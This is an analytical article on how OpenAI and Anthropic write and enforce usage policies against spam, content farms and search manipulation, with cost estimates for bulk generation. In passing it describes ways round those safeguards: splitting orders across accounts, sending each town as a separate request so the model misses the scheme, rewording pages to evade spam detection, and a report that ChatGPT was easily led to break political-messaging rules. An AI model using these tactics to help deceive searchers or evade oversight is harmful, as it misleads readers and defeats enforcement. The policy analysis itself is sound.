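# AI developers' usage policies on spam and scaled content generation

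## What spam, content farms and search manipulation are, and who sets the rules

Large language models are programs that write text on request. Their developers, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), sell access to people who ask a model one question at a time and to businesses that want thousands of product descriptions, translations or customer replies a day. These companies forbid their customers to use the models for spam. Text written for spam can look exactly like text written for a permitted purpose, and several companies with different interests set the rules that separate the two.

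A marketing agency might ask a model for 500 web pages advertising a plumber who has one workshop and one phone number. Each page would carry the same 300 words about burst pipes and fair prices, slightly reworded, and name a different town, so that anyone searching for a plumber in one of those towns finds a page that looks local. The text would contain nothing dangerous and possibly nothing false.

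Several parties could still object, on different grounds. A woman with a flooded kitchen wanted a nearby plumber and reached one two hours away. She can complain that the page misled her, though she has much less to complain about if he does drive out to her town. A rival plumber who really works in that town finds his own page pushed down the search results. The model's developer has a contract with the agency, which accepted terms forbidding spam when it opened its account. The search engine also has a rule that closely fits the case. Google's spam policies for web search list "doorway abuse", which includes pages aimed at particular regions or cities that funnel visitors to one page. An older version of the rule, which the trade site Search Engine Roundtable reproduced in *Google Doorway Pages Algorithm & Guidelines Updated*, fit even more closely because it listed similar pages on one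 site that were designed to rank for city or state names.

The same request could come from a chain with 500 branches, with each page giving a branch's address, opening hours and call-out fee. The template and number of pages would be the same, but most of the objections would no longer apply. The request alone therefore doesn't show whether the pages are objectionable, which makes it harder to write a rule about them.

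### Volume, deception and lack of value

Spam, in the broad sense relevant to AI developers, is unwanted or manipulative content sent or published in bulk. Most developers ban it in their usage policies (the contract rules on what customers may not do with a model) without defining it. Google defines spam more narrowly for its search engine, as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. That definition covers a single web page stuffed with invisible keywords, even though nobody sent it to anyone, but not a million unsolicited emails, which their recipients would consider spam.

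A content farm is a site or group of sites that publishes many cheaply made pages, mainly to attract search traffic, advertising money or influence. Search manipulation is the use of deceptive techniques to make a search engine rank content highly or an AI system repeat it in answers. AI answers are a recent addition to this definition. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Google confirmed on 15 May 2026 that its spam policies also apply to the AI-generated answers at the top of its search results.

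Three features help to tell these apart: volume, deception, and lack of value to the reader. None of them is enough alone.

Volume is the easiest sign of spam to measure but probably the least reliable. A weather service may publish 10,000 pages, one for each town in a country, that differ only in a name and some numbers, and each page is useful to people in that town. Even identical text on many sites can be acceptable. Google has a separate rule against outside content that a site hosts mainly to exploit the site's good ranking, but it lists wire services and newspapers that carry syndicated news as examples that do not break the rule.

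Neither deception nor lack of value is enough to make a text spam. If an employee asks a model for a single email telling his manager about a dentist's appointment that doesn't exist, the email is a lie but hardly spam. A holiday diary that repeats what every guidebook contains wrongs nobody if no stranger will read it.

Spam, content farms and search manipulation involve different combinations of volume, low value, deception and unwanted contact. A content farm needs volume and usually has little value, but it doesn't need deception. Its owner could publish 4,000 accurate but dull articles on boiling eggs under his own name. Bulk email is spam when it is sent in volume to people who didn't want it, even if every word is true. Search manipulation depends on deception, often of a ranking system and only indirectly of a reader. It doesn't need volume; one of Google's examples is white text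 on a white background, which works on a single page, even if the visible part of that page is useful.

All three features often occur together. Another of Google's examples is a forum comment in which someone named Paul thanks the author for the great info and signs off with a string of phrases about the best pizza in San Diego. One such comment is a small nuisance, but ten thousand of them, posted on forums unrelated to pizza, are bulk text that is worthless to readers and meant to mislead a ranking system about how popular Paul's restaurant is.

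The plumber's 500 pages are high in volume and have little value to most of the people who will land on them. Whether they deceive depends on how far he is willing to drive and what the pages imply about where he is based. Google would probably also consider them under "scaled content abuse", its term for generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. The word "mainly" makes this definition hard to apply because it refers to the plumber's purpose, which nobody can determine from a 300-word page about burst pipes.

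### How a customer orders text in bulk

The agency will send its 500 requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model without a person typing each one into a chat window. For each town in a spreadsheet, a short program inserts the name into a fixed instruction, sends the instruction to the AI developer's servers, and saves the page that comes back. Someone with modest programming skills can write this program in an afternoon or ask a model to write it.

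The program sends an API key with every request, a long secret string of characters that works as both account number and password. The key identifies which account to bill, and anyone who gets hold of it can spend that account's money. It helps developers control spam because it links thousands of separate requests to one customer. That link is only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of who the customer is, since one person can open ten accounts under ten names and get separate keys for each.

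A rate limit caps how many requests, or how much text, an account may process in a given time. Developers need these limits to share computing capacity among customers, and the limits also slow abuse slightly. At a hypothetical limit of 500 requests a minute, the plumber's pages would take one minute and 10,000 articles would take twenty. A spammer who finds that too slow can spread the work over several accounts.

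### Four places to stop it

A developer can stop such content through its contract with the customer, the model's own behaviour and the monitoring of accounts. The search engine or site that receives the text can also stop it. Google is unusual in being able to do both, because it sells a model and also runs the search engine that much of the spam is meant to manipulate.

The contract is the usage policy, which some companies call an acceptable use policy. It cannot prevent violations by itself, since a customer can agree to it and then break it, but it gives the developer a stated ground for warning a customer or closing an account. It is also the only layer where a rule about purpose makes straightforward sense, because customers know why they want 500 pages.

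Developers also train their models to refuse some requests and handle others with care. Some publish a description of the behaviour they want, called a model specification. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution. If the agency pastes all 500 towns into one request, the model has the details of the whole scheme and could decline or ask whether the plumber serves those towns. But if the program sends each town as a separate request, the model handles each one without information about the others, so each looks like a small business asking for one web page. Refusing such requests would also deny help to honest plumbers.

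Account-level monitoring is meant to close this gap. Here the developer looks for abuse in the pattern of an account's requests, or of several linked accounts: the same instruction 500 times with one word changed, for example. The pattern is only a reason to look closer, because the weather service produces it too. There is a further complication when the customer is itself a company with users of its own, say a website that sells AI-written marketing copy. One abusive user then hides among thousands of ordinary ones behind a single key. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for programmers, asks companies in this position to attach to each request a stable identifier for the individual user, in a form that protects the user's privacy. (The same guide describes automatic filters that can interrupt GPT-5.6 models in the middle of an answer. Those are for cyberattacks and biology.)

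The last layer is whoever receives the text. An email provider can filter it, and a forum moderator can delete it. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers, and a site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. This layer has two advantages over the others. First, Google can examine all 500 pages of the finished site together, whereas the model was given one town at a time. Second, Google can act on the pages regardless of who or what wrote them. This matters a lot for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, because the developer never learns what people write with the model and has no account to monitor or close.

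Enforcement by the platforms that receive the content is limited because it comes late and applies only on those platforms. Google demotes a page only after it has been published, and the page stays on the web. Demotion may have little effect on a content farm that gets its readers from social media.

### What 10,000 articles cost

In the past, spammers who wanted readable text had to pay someone to write it. A content farm that wants 10,000 articles of 800 words each can now use a cheap model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is a natural choice, since the current edition of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends it for "focused, high-volume tasks".

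Developers charge by the token, a unit of text that may be a whole word, part of one or a punctuation mark. As a rule of thumb, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, one token is about three-quarters of an English word. The price list for programmers, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, gives Luna's standard rates in late November 2026 as $0.10 per million tokens of input (the instructions) and $0.50 per million tokens of output (the text that the model writes). The output then comes to:

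- 10,000 articles × 800 words = 8,000,000 words
- 8,000,000 words ÷ 0.75 words per token ≈ 10.67 million tokens
- 10.67 million tokens × $0.50 per million ≈ $5.33

At 300 tokens per article, the instructions add 3 million tokens, or 30 cents, bringing the total to about $5.63. Some models also generate hidden "reasoning" tokens before they answer, which OpenAI bills as output. The total excludes these because a customer can switch reasoning off in Luna. The plumber's 500 pages of 300 words each would cost 10 cents to write.

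Developers usually give a discount for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests at once and collects the results later. OpenAI's batch rates are half its standard ones, which would bring the cost of the 10,000 articles down to about $2.80. A content farm with higher standards could instead use GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI recommends for clear, natural writing. At $5 per million output tokens, the articles would cost about $53. With the flagship, GPT-6 Astra, they would cost $533 plus the cost of its reasoning.

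Luna's price has fallen quickly, but the lowest price per token has not fallen steadily. From 30 July 2026, OpenAI charged $1.20 per million output tokens for the previous version, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the output for the same order would have cost $12.80. Less than eight weeks later, the new version arrived at less than half the previous version's rate, as Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. *OpenAI models & pricing*, a list by the software vendor Future AGI, shows GPT-5 nano, a small model from August 2025, at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, which is below Luna's price a year later.

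The price of a given quality has fallen much more consistently. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. The fall is steepest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the yearly fall ranges from about threefold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

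None of these researchers measured the price of a passable article about plumbing, and there is no particular reason to expect it to follow the price of a correct answer in physics. The exact rate hardly matters to a content farm any more, because when the writing costs $5.63, another 13-fold drop saves about five dollars.

The remaining cost is checking. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article made the general point that real work also involves retries, verification and a person who signs off, and that these probably get cheaper much more slowly than the model does. An editor who spent five minutes on each of the 10,000 articles would need 833 hours. An honest publisher has to pay for those hours or for some substitute, but a content farm can skip them.

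## OpenAI's rules on mass writing, from 2020 to the policy of November 2026

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 with a family of models called GPT-3, at first to only a few customers. In the launch announcement, it promised to end access for "obviously harmful use-cases", including spam, harassment, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). OpenAI gave control over misuse as one reason for selling access. It could cut off an API customer, but not someone who had downloaded its earlier model GPT-2.

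Cutting off a customer only helps once the abuse has started, so by September 2020 OpenAI also required developers to pass a "production review" before launching anything built on GPT-3. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how risky it was and what the developer planned to do about misuse. They also asked how "open-ended" it was, a question that probably mattered most for bulk writing. OpenAI considered a tool especially easy to misuse if it let people generate large amounts of text from any instruction. It listed a narrow topic, a limit on length and a person who checks the output among the features that made a tool safer.

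### What a writing tool could do in 2021

The changelog at the end of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to 26 February 2021, when OpenAI "clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators". The word "clarified" suggests that OpenAI already considered these tools forbidden and that some developers hadn't realised. Two weeks later the company added detailed requirements for specific types of application.

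Some of those requirements are still on record because developers quoted them on OpenAI's forum. In June 2021, someone asked there whether they could build a tool to help their team write blog posts. The replies, in *Can i Launch an app for blog content creation?*, included the limits for such tools. Each user could get at most 9 generations (pieces of text from the model) a minute and 135 an hour, with no more than 3 per click. The developer also had to prevent anyone from turning the tool into a general text generator. Another forum member explained that the tool could suggest ideas and refine a draft but could not write the whole post.

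These limits were tight enough that someone working at full speed would have used up the hourly allowance in 15 minutes. Even if each generation had been a complete page, one user would have needed almost four hours for the plumber's 500 pages and about 74 hours for a content farm's 10,000 articles.

OpenAI also capped the length of the output, though, so a generation could not be a complete page. In *What are you building with GPT-3?* (July 2021), on Indie Hackers, a forum for people who start small online businesses, one developer recalled a tool that wrote product descriptions in Polish. It was about 80% finished and had impressed people who saw it. Then he read the safety guidelines properly and found that his descriptions were about four times too long. The shortened versions were "very short and useless", and his team gave up. He had heard that established applications could ask OpenAI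 for wider limits in return for detailed usage data, which would mean that the cap restricted newcomers most.

The rules for social media were stricter. In a forum thread from September 2021, *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, developers assumed that OpenAI forbade tools that produced posts ready to copy and paste. One thought that a tool for reworking the user's own draft would be acceptable. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* required people who published GPT-3's text themselves to review each generation by hand before posting it, attribute it to themselves or their company, and label it as AI-generated. An account that posted automatically would have broken the review requirement.

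Developers found some of this inconsistent. In *Discrepency on Usage Guidelines*, one of them pointed out that OpenAI encouraged copywriting and article writing as one of GPT-3's most powerful uses, yet disapproved of a tool that wrote a significant part of a YouTube script. A respondent, apparently from OpenAI's staff, conceded the point and said script writing was fine if a human stayed involved. OpenAI simplified its guidelines on copywriting and articles on 19 January 2022.

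### Asking permission

To get approval, developers filled in a form called the Pre-Launch Review Request. They gave a LinkedIn profile and a company website, if they had them, and described the application's main use and the longest input and output it would handle. They also had to submit a video showing each feature, including at least one attempt to enter something irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI typically answered within two business days with an approval, further questions or sometimes a refusal.

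Two days is a short wait, and the uncertainty was probably a bigger burden. Tingiris (2021) warned in *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for programmers, that OpenAI judged each application individually and that developers could only find out whether theirs was acceptable by submitting it. They had to film it working, so they needed at least a working version before they got an answer.

Price was also an obstacle to bulk writing at the time. According to the form, GPT-3's davinci model cost about $60 per million tokens. At that rate, the output for 10,000 articles of 800 words each would have cost $640, compared with $5.33 on GPT-6 Luna in late 2026.

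In November 2021, OpenAI ended the waiting list for API access but kept the review. Its announcement included new content guidelines, which defined spam as "Unsolicited bulk content" (OpenAI, 2021). The guidelines listed deception separately, so unsolicited bulk email counted as spam even if it was truthful. OpenAI's current policy does not define spam.

The definition fits web pages less well, since readers find them by searching. OpenAI could still have objected to the plumber's 500 pages under the deception entry if they misled people about where he worked, but a content farm with accurate articles would have broken neither rule.

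### The misuse OpenAI found

In March 2022, after almost two years of selling access to GPT-3, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*. The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malware, but it reported stopping hundreds of actors who were attempting a much wider range of misuse. Its examples of what it had underestimated were "spam promotions for dubious medical products" and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. It did not say how many of the actors were attempting to produce spam.

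A footnote gives more detail on the rules for writing tools. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because earlier influence operations had used long misleading articles written by hand. It then found in a pilot study of long-form generation that the restrictions "had little effect on policy violations". It came to suspect that short texts amplifying misleading content were the greater danger.

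OpenAI published no figures from the pilot, which involved a small number of customers who presumably knew that the company was watching them. The result is still plausible. An advertisement for a miracle pill fits in two sentences, so a cap on length would hardly hinder the person selling it, though it made the Polish product descriptions useless.

OpenAI was more positive about rate limits, which it had intended to curb spam and misleading content and which also turned out to help customers control their spending. It also acknowledged a problem that neither kind of limit solves, which is that fully automated copywriting can benefit the people who use it and still be bad for "the information ecosystem as a whole". This concern applies to honest customers as well as spammers, and it is hard to turn into a rule that an individual customer could violate.

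### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI phased out the review during 2022. In March it reorganised its guidelines around App Review, which had a simpler form. From 25 October, developers still submitted their applications but no longer had to wait for approval if they complied with the policies. In its changelog, OpenAI described this as a move to an "outcomes-based approach". On 9 November, it stopped requiring developers to register applications and announced that it would look for violations using both automated and manual methods.

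OpenAI attributed the end of the waiting list to progress with its safeguards and, later, to greater confidence that it could detect and respond to misuse. It had also said that it expected to keep making the process easier for developers. In the changelog entry for November 2022, it named the new method but gave no reason for the change.

Growth was probably another reason. Nine months after the launch, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications, which produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day, equivalent to about 5.6 million articles of 800 words. Reviewers could inspect 300 applications but could not read all their output, and tens of thousands of developers were already building more. Three weeks after ending registration, OpenAI released ChatGPT, where people send requests directly to the model, so there is no outside developer's application to review.

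The two approaches detect different problems. Reviewers could ask what the text was for and require a limit or a human check before any pages were generated, but they depended on honest answers. The developer of the Polish tool was honest and withdrew after reading the rules. A spammer could describe a harmless application and then run a different one, or sign up as an ordinary user of a copywriting tool that had already passed review.

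Monitoring burdens honest developers much less, because they can launch without asking, and it checks what customers actually do rather than what they said they would do. Its disadvantage is delay. OpenAI closed the account behind AkiraBot, a program that sent AI-written advertising messages to small businesses' websites, only after security researchers reported it. By then, according to OODA Loop, the activity had gone unnoticed for four months. A review before launch might not have stopped it either, since people who write software to get past spam filters would presumably also lie on a form.

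Monitoring also shifts some of the burden to customers whose accounts OpenAI closes by mistake. A developer who failed the review lost a planned product, but one who is wrongly banned may lose a product that people already pay for. OpenAI lets customers appeal. The size of the burden depends on how often OpenAI makes such mistakes and how clearly customers can tell in advance what it forbids.

### One word in the current policy

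In February 2023, OpenAI merged its rules on applications and content. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) listed "Fraudulent or deceptive activity" as a forbidden use but had no separate entry for spam, and it dropped the three-word definition. Some duties from the GPT-3 period remained in a weaker form. For example, consumer products that generated or summarised news had to tell readers that they used AI and explain its limitations. OpenAI might first ask a developer who violated the policy to make changes, and it reserved suspension for repeated or serious violations.

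OpenAI added guidance for particular services in January 2024 and replaced it in October 2025 with one set of rules for all its products. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) banned any use for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". The version that took effect on 20 November 2026 has the same wording and defines none of the five terms. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists no changes on spam. The changes it lists mainly concern training rival models, protecting young people, high-stakes decisions and national security.

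The clause doesn't define spam, so the best clue to its meaning is where OpenAI placed it. It belongs to a section called "Empower people", under a general ban on using OpenAI's services to manipulate or deceive people, interfere with their rights or exploit their vulnerabilities. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) groups spam similarly, listing it under "Misleading Activities" with phishing and fake storefronts. In 2021, OpenAI treated spam as content that people hadn't asked for, whether or not it was true, but by 2025 the company seems to have seen it mainly as a kind of deception.

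The difference matters for honest senders. A roofer who asks a model for 2,000 polite, accurate emails to homeowners who have never heard of him would be a spammer under the 2021 definition. He probably still is under the current clause, because most people would call those emails spam, but he could argue that he has deceived nobody. The policy's wording doesn't settle the question for him or for the plumber's agency, which is in a similar position.

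*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of usage policies across the industry, says that these policies list specific subcategories of forbidden content and authorise the developer to punish violations. OpenAI's policy lists subcategories for biometric data, with separate entries for facial recognition databases, real-time identification in public and inferring emotions at work, but it covers spam in a single word. The penalties in the study include account bans and limits on the number of queries. Query limits suit spam well because they reduce its volume without cutting the customer off.

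The November 2026 policy again requires a few kinds of customer to get approval in advance. These are national security bodies, law enforcement bodies and "model-access intermediaries", which give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. Companies that only use a model to power their application's features are exempt. A website that sells AI-written marketing copy can therefore launch without OpenAI's approval, which it would have needed in 2021.

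### Why campaign messages have clearer rules

OpenAI has written a detailed rule about bulk text in political campaigning. *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page that accompanies the policy, defines political campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and gives examples of what OpenAI permits and forbids.

Campaign staff may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events, write internal memos and brainstorm slogans. They may also use it to draft a speech, provided that a person delivers it. They may not use it to create campaign emails, texts or social media posts, run a chatbot for voters or work out which voter should receive which message. OpenAI's suggested test is whether the campaign is building a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale, or that distributes them automatically.

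The page sets no number at which messaging becomes "scaled", and the number of texts doesn't seem to be the deciding factor. A single speech may reach a million people on television and remain within the rules. A campaign that asked for 500 versions of a letter, one for each town, would break them, even if a volunteer read every letter before it went out. OpenAI states explicitly that human review does not make individualised messages acceptable. In the GPT-3 period, a human check had been enough to make the YouTube script acceptable.

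OpenAI can draw this line partly because it is willing to forbid honest campaigning as well as dishonest campaigning. The Daily Beast reported in January 2024 that the company was still studying how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion and would not allow applications for campaigning until it knew more. On its current help page, OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. Neither reason depends on whether a particular message is true or whether its recipient wants it, so OpenAI doesn't have to judge either question.

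The same test would not work for commerce because it would catch a shop's weekly newsletter and a retailer's 10,000 product descriptions, the sort of high-volume work that OpenAI sells its cheaper models to do. A rule against commercial spam has to distinguish these from the roofer's emails by judging their purpose or what recipients want.

OpenAI could still publish examples, as it does for campaigns, showing how it would treat 500 pages for a chain with 500 branches and 500 pages for a plumber with one workshop. One argument for leaving the word undefined is that spammers would also read the examples and keep their pages just within what is allowed.

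Detailed rules also need enforcement. OpenAI's policy banned high-volume campaign material in 2023, but Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reports that The Washington Post had little trouble getting ChatGPT to break the rules on political messaging. A clearer definition would mainly help customers who want to comply, such as the developer who abandoned his Polish product descriptions after reading the guidelines.

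## Anthropic's usage policy of November 2026

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, forbids customers to "promote or facilitate the generation or distribution of spam" but, like OpenAI's policy, does not define spam. It differs from OpenAI's in its detailed clauses on fake sites, hidden sponsors and linked accounts, which settle many cases of mass-produced writing without anyone having to decide what counts as spam.

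The policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud provider or another company's product. Someone who buys marketing copy from a website that runs on Claude therefore has to follow the policy, even if they have never heard of Anthropic.

### What changed after 2023

The nine words on spam are among the oldest in the policy. They appeared in Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) and again in its *Usage Policy* (2024). Most of the other rules that affect mass content are newer or have changed a lot.

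| Subject | September 2023 | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Ban, no definition | Same words | Same words |
| Fake identities and campaigns | Short bans on "coordinated inauthentic behavior" and misleading reviews | Bans on fake personas, reviews and media | A separate section with six clauses |
| Seeding the sources of search and AI answers | No specific rule | No specific rule | Ban, if the content misrepresents where it comes from |
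| Multiple accounts | No rule | Ban on coordinating malicious activity | Wider ban, which also covers opening accounts to avoid detection |
| Other platforms' terms | No rule | No rule | Ban on circumventing them |
| Automated publishing | No rule | On the high-risk list | Not on the high-risk list |

Another version, from September 2025, falls between those in the last two columns. Anthropic's summary of that revision, *Usage policy update* (2025), covers cyberattacks, political content, law enforcement and high-risk uses, but not spam.

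Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications of existing rules. Even if that is true, the changes may matter to customers. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that once a rule is explicit, a company's clients or its own lawyers can cite it against the company.

### Twelve sites that agree with each other

Suppose the plumber's agency gives up on the 500 town pages and builds twelve websites instead. One looks like a homeowners' guide, another looks like a local newspaper, and a third is labelled an independent ranking of tradesmen. All twelve name the plumber as the best in the county. When someone asks a chatbot for a plumber, it searches the web, finds several sources that agree, and recommends him.

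The agency's network of sites breaks the policy in several ways. The new section, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", forbids fake media outlets that mislead people about their origin. It also forbids distributing content through seemingly independent websites to hide their common source. Customers may not seed content (plant it where a search engine or chatbot will find it and use it in an answer) if it "misrepresents its origin, authorship, or independence". Anthropic's example is a network of sites that pose as unaffiliated and back up each other's claims, which is what the agency has built.

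The seeding clause has no exception for true claims, so it applies even if the plumber really is the best in the county. The network makes one agency's twelve recommendations look as if they came from twelve strangers, which would be much better evidence. The clause also sets no minimum network size, so two sites could be enough.

Volume alone, however, doesn't break the rule. If the plumber published 10,000 pages praising himself on his own site, under his own name, nobody could mistake them for independent advice.

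A false claim can also fall outside the clause. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website in which he called himself a world-champion hot dog eater. By the next day, AI tools including ChatGPT and Gemini had picked up the claim, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Germain had seeded a source and manipulated the answers, but he used his own site and did not hide the article's origin or author. If he had used Claude to write the article, the policy's separate ban on misleading information about a person would have been a better basis for objecting.

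The clause also does not forbid people from influencing AI answers by honest means. For example, a shop may ask Claude to rewrite its product pages so that chatbots can quote them more easily, as long as the pages are clearly the shop's own.

Anthropic says it already prohibited networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, but that the rules were scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The older texts mostly support this. The 2023 ban on "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (accounts or sites that work together while pretending to be unconnected) would probably have covered the twelve sites. The 2024 version covered them less clearly, because it banned fake personas that mislead others about where content comes from, and the agency could have avoided personas by leaving its articles unsigned. The 2025 version banned artificial movements that misrepresent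 their source or scale, but only political ones.

The new section applies to both political and commercial deception. Anthropic wrote it after seeing state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms run such networks with Claude. It also forbids building tools for deceptive campaigns and selling such campaigns as a service. The agency would therefore break the policy by advertising its network to other plumbers, even before publishing a page for them.

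### Four thousand articles about eggs

The egg site from the first section has 4,000 accurate but dull articles on boiling eggs. Its owner puts his name at the bottom of every page, has only one site and one Claude account, and doesn't pretend to be anyone else. The policy's section on deceptive campaigns therefore doesn't apply to him, and whether he may use Claude depends largely on what Anthropic means by "spam".

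There are some clues to what the policy means by "spam". The spam clause is in a section on "Fraudulent, Abusive, or Predatory Practices", next to counterfeit goods, phishing and forged documents. Most of the other practices in that section involve cheating or exploiting somebody, which the egg site doesn't do. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, Anthropic's help page about models that act on a user's behalf, uses "spam" as a verb. It forbids customers to spam government services, emergency systems and crisis helplines, where staff have to deal with whatever arrives, whereas people can ignore an article about eggs. The page's other examples of "scaled abuse" include click farming and manipulated traffic figures but not low-value web pages, though Anthropic doesn't present the list as complete.

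The word "generation" is the best clue against the owner. If Anthropic had only unwanted messages in mind, a ban on distributing them would have covered most of the problem. Anthropic also bans generating spam, so it treats some text as spam before anyone has distributed it, which suits a content farm better than an email campaign. People who work in search also routinely call content farms spam, and Anthropic may have used the word as they do.

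The wording seems to favour the owner slightly, but not by enough for him to build a business on it.

Until November 2026, Anthropic had a clearer rule for publishers who automated their content. The 2024 policy classed the automatic generation and publication of media content as a high-risk use, along with legal advice and medical diagnosis. Publishers had to disclose their use of AI and, in some cases, have a qualified professional review the text. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the 2025 version kept this category. The current version drops it, as *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* (Southern, 2026) also noted.

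The duty to review was never strict. The 2024 text required review only for advice, recommendations or subjective decisions that directly affect individuals, and merely encouraged it for other content. A page on how long to boil an egg gives advice of a sort, but hardly the sort that needs a qualified professional. A strict duty would have hurt content farms more than any ban on spam, because checking is the expensive part of producing content. The duty to disclose was probably more useful than the duty to review, since it was easy to follow and to check.

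The new high-risk list covers recommendations about a particular person's health, money, housing, job or legal status, so automated publishing would seem out of place on it. Anthropic could have moved the disclosure requirement to another part of the policy, which still requires public-facing chatbots to identify themselves as AI but has no such general rule for web pages.

### Whether Google's spam rules count as "terms"

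Anthropic also forbids behaviour that would "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", which might apply to the egg site. Neither the 2023 policy nor the June 2024 version contained this rule. If "terms" includes a search engine's spam rules, the site's owner would violate Anthropic's policy whenever he broke Google's ban on scaled content abuse.

There is a reasonable case for this reading. A search engine is a service, and Google publishes rules for the sites that appear in its results. Its automated spam detection, which Southern identified as SpamBrain, is a guardrail in the ordinary sense. Someone who asks Claude to reword 500 near-identical pages so that SpamBrain won't detect the resemblance is trying to get around it. This reading would also give Anthropic a published description of what makes mass-produced pages abusive, which its own policy lacks.

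The case against it starts with the word "terms", which usually means a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) is one: it describes itself as a contract, incorporates the usage policy, and binds people who use the service. The owner of the egg site needn't have agreed to anything with Google. Google found his pages and listed them, and its spam policies tell him what could cost him his place in the results. (If he earns his money through Google's advertising programme, he has accepted a contract with Google, and whatever it requires of his pages would count.)

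"Circumvent" is also a problem, because it means more than failing to comply. The egg site's owner has done nothing to stop Google from reading all 4,000 pages, concluding that they are worthless and demoting them.

It would also be odd for Anthropic to let Google, or any other search engine, change what Claude's customers may do by editing a page on its own website. And if the clause already imported Google's rules, which have explicitly covered AI answers since May 2026, Anthropic would have had little reason to write a narrower seeding clause of its own. That last argument is weak, though, because the policy repeats itself elsewhere, such as by banning fake personas in two different sections.

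The narrower reading is more convincing. The clause covers evasion, such as a site that shows Google's software one page and human visitors another, or a program that slips comments past a forum's filter. It probably doesn't cover pages that are merely thin, so whether the owner's pages break the policy still depends on what "spam" means.

### An agency with 50 clients

A marketing agency that writes for 50 businesses produces more text than the egg site but has a better claim to be legitimate. Each client knows the agency uses Claude. Each website names the business it promotes, so a reader of the roofer's page knows the roofer is behind it.

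One agency writes all 50 sites, but this does not break the clause on networks, because that clause forbids hiding a common source behind outlets that look independent, and these businesses really are independent. Ordinary product copy would not break the seeding clause either, even across 25,000 pages. The agency has to be careful mainly when its clients' sites mention one another. If the kitchen fitter's blog calls the plumber "the firm we always ring", and the two have never met, the agency has invented an independent recommendation, and that sentence alone could break the seeding clause.

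The policy is less clear about authorship. Suppose that Claude writes an article about boilers and the plumber signs it. Earlier versions banned "presenting results as human-generated", and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an entry in a tracker of companies' terms, still recorded that phrase in April 2026. On a strict reading, the plumber's signature broke that rule. The current policy drops the phrase and concentrates on people who impersonate others, invent personas or make a bot pass for a human, so signing the article as an imaginary heating engineer with 30 years' experience would still be a violation. Anthropic presumably didn't mean to stop a real plumber from signing an article he has read and approved, much as company directors have long used speechwriters, although a clause that mentions "authorship" leaves some doubt.

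The agency should also tell its clients that it uses Claude. The 2023 and 2024 policies banned plagiarism and academic dishonesty. The current one bans plagiarism and submitting "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution", with no mention of schools or universities. Anthropic may still be thinking of students, but an agency that secretly gives Claude's text to a client who paid for a human copywriter would fit the new wording quite well.

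Opening a separate account for each client would make the agency's billing easier. The policy forbids customers to create multiple accounts in order to avoid detection, get around product guardrails, or send identical or similar inputs "that otherwise violate" the rules. Easier billing isn't one of these purposes. The word "otherwise" means that repetition is a violation only if the text breaks some other rule. Customers can therefore send the same instruction thousands of times for a good reason, as the weather service does for its 10,000 towns. For the same reason, this clause doesn't make the egg site's articles spam either.

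The 2024 version listed opening several accounts to escape detection as an example of coordinating malicious activity. Anthropic now lists it separately, alongside such activity, so the company no longer seems to need evidence of a larger scheme. That makes the rule easier to apply to a spammer who splits an order across ten accounts, each with too little activity to attract attention.

Another clause in the same section forbids using automation to create accounts or "to engage in spammy behavior". Every customer who writes a program for the API uses automation, so the second prohibition depends on the meaning of "spammy", which Anthropic doesn't define either. Because the section concerns abuse of Anthropic's own platform, the phrase probably refers to things like mass sign-ups and floods of junk requests, not the quality of what a customer later publishes.

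Anthropic does not object to marketing agencies as such. A new paragraph in the 2026 policy states that the rules concern how customers use Claude and "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". The 2023 version came closer to doing that, since its list of prohibited business uses included political campaigning and lobbying. The new paragraph helps the agency and, a little, the egg site. Publishing cheap pages to earn advertising money is a line of business, so Anthropic would have to object to something about the pages or how their owner uses Claude, though it could still call the pages spam.

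### Acting on suspicion

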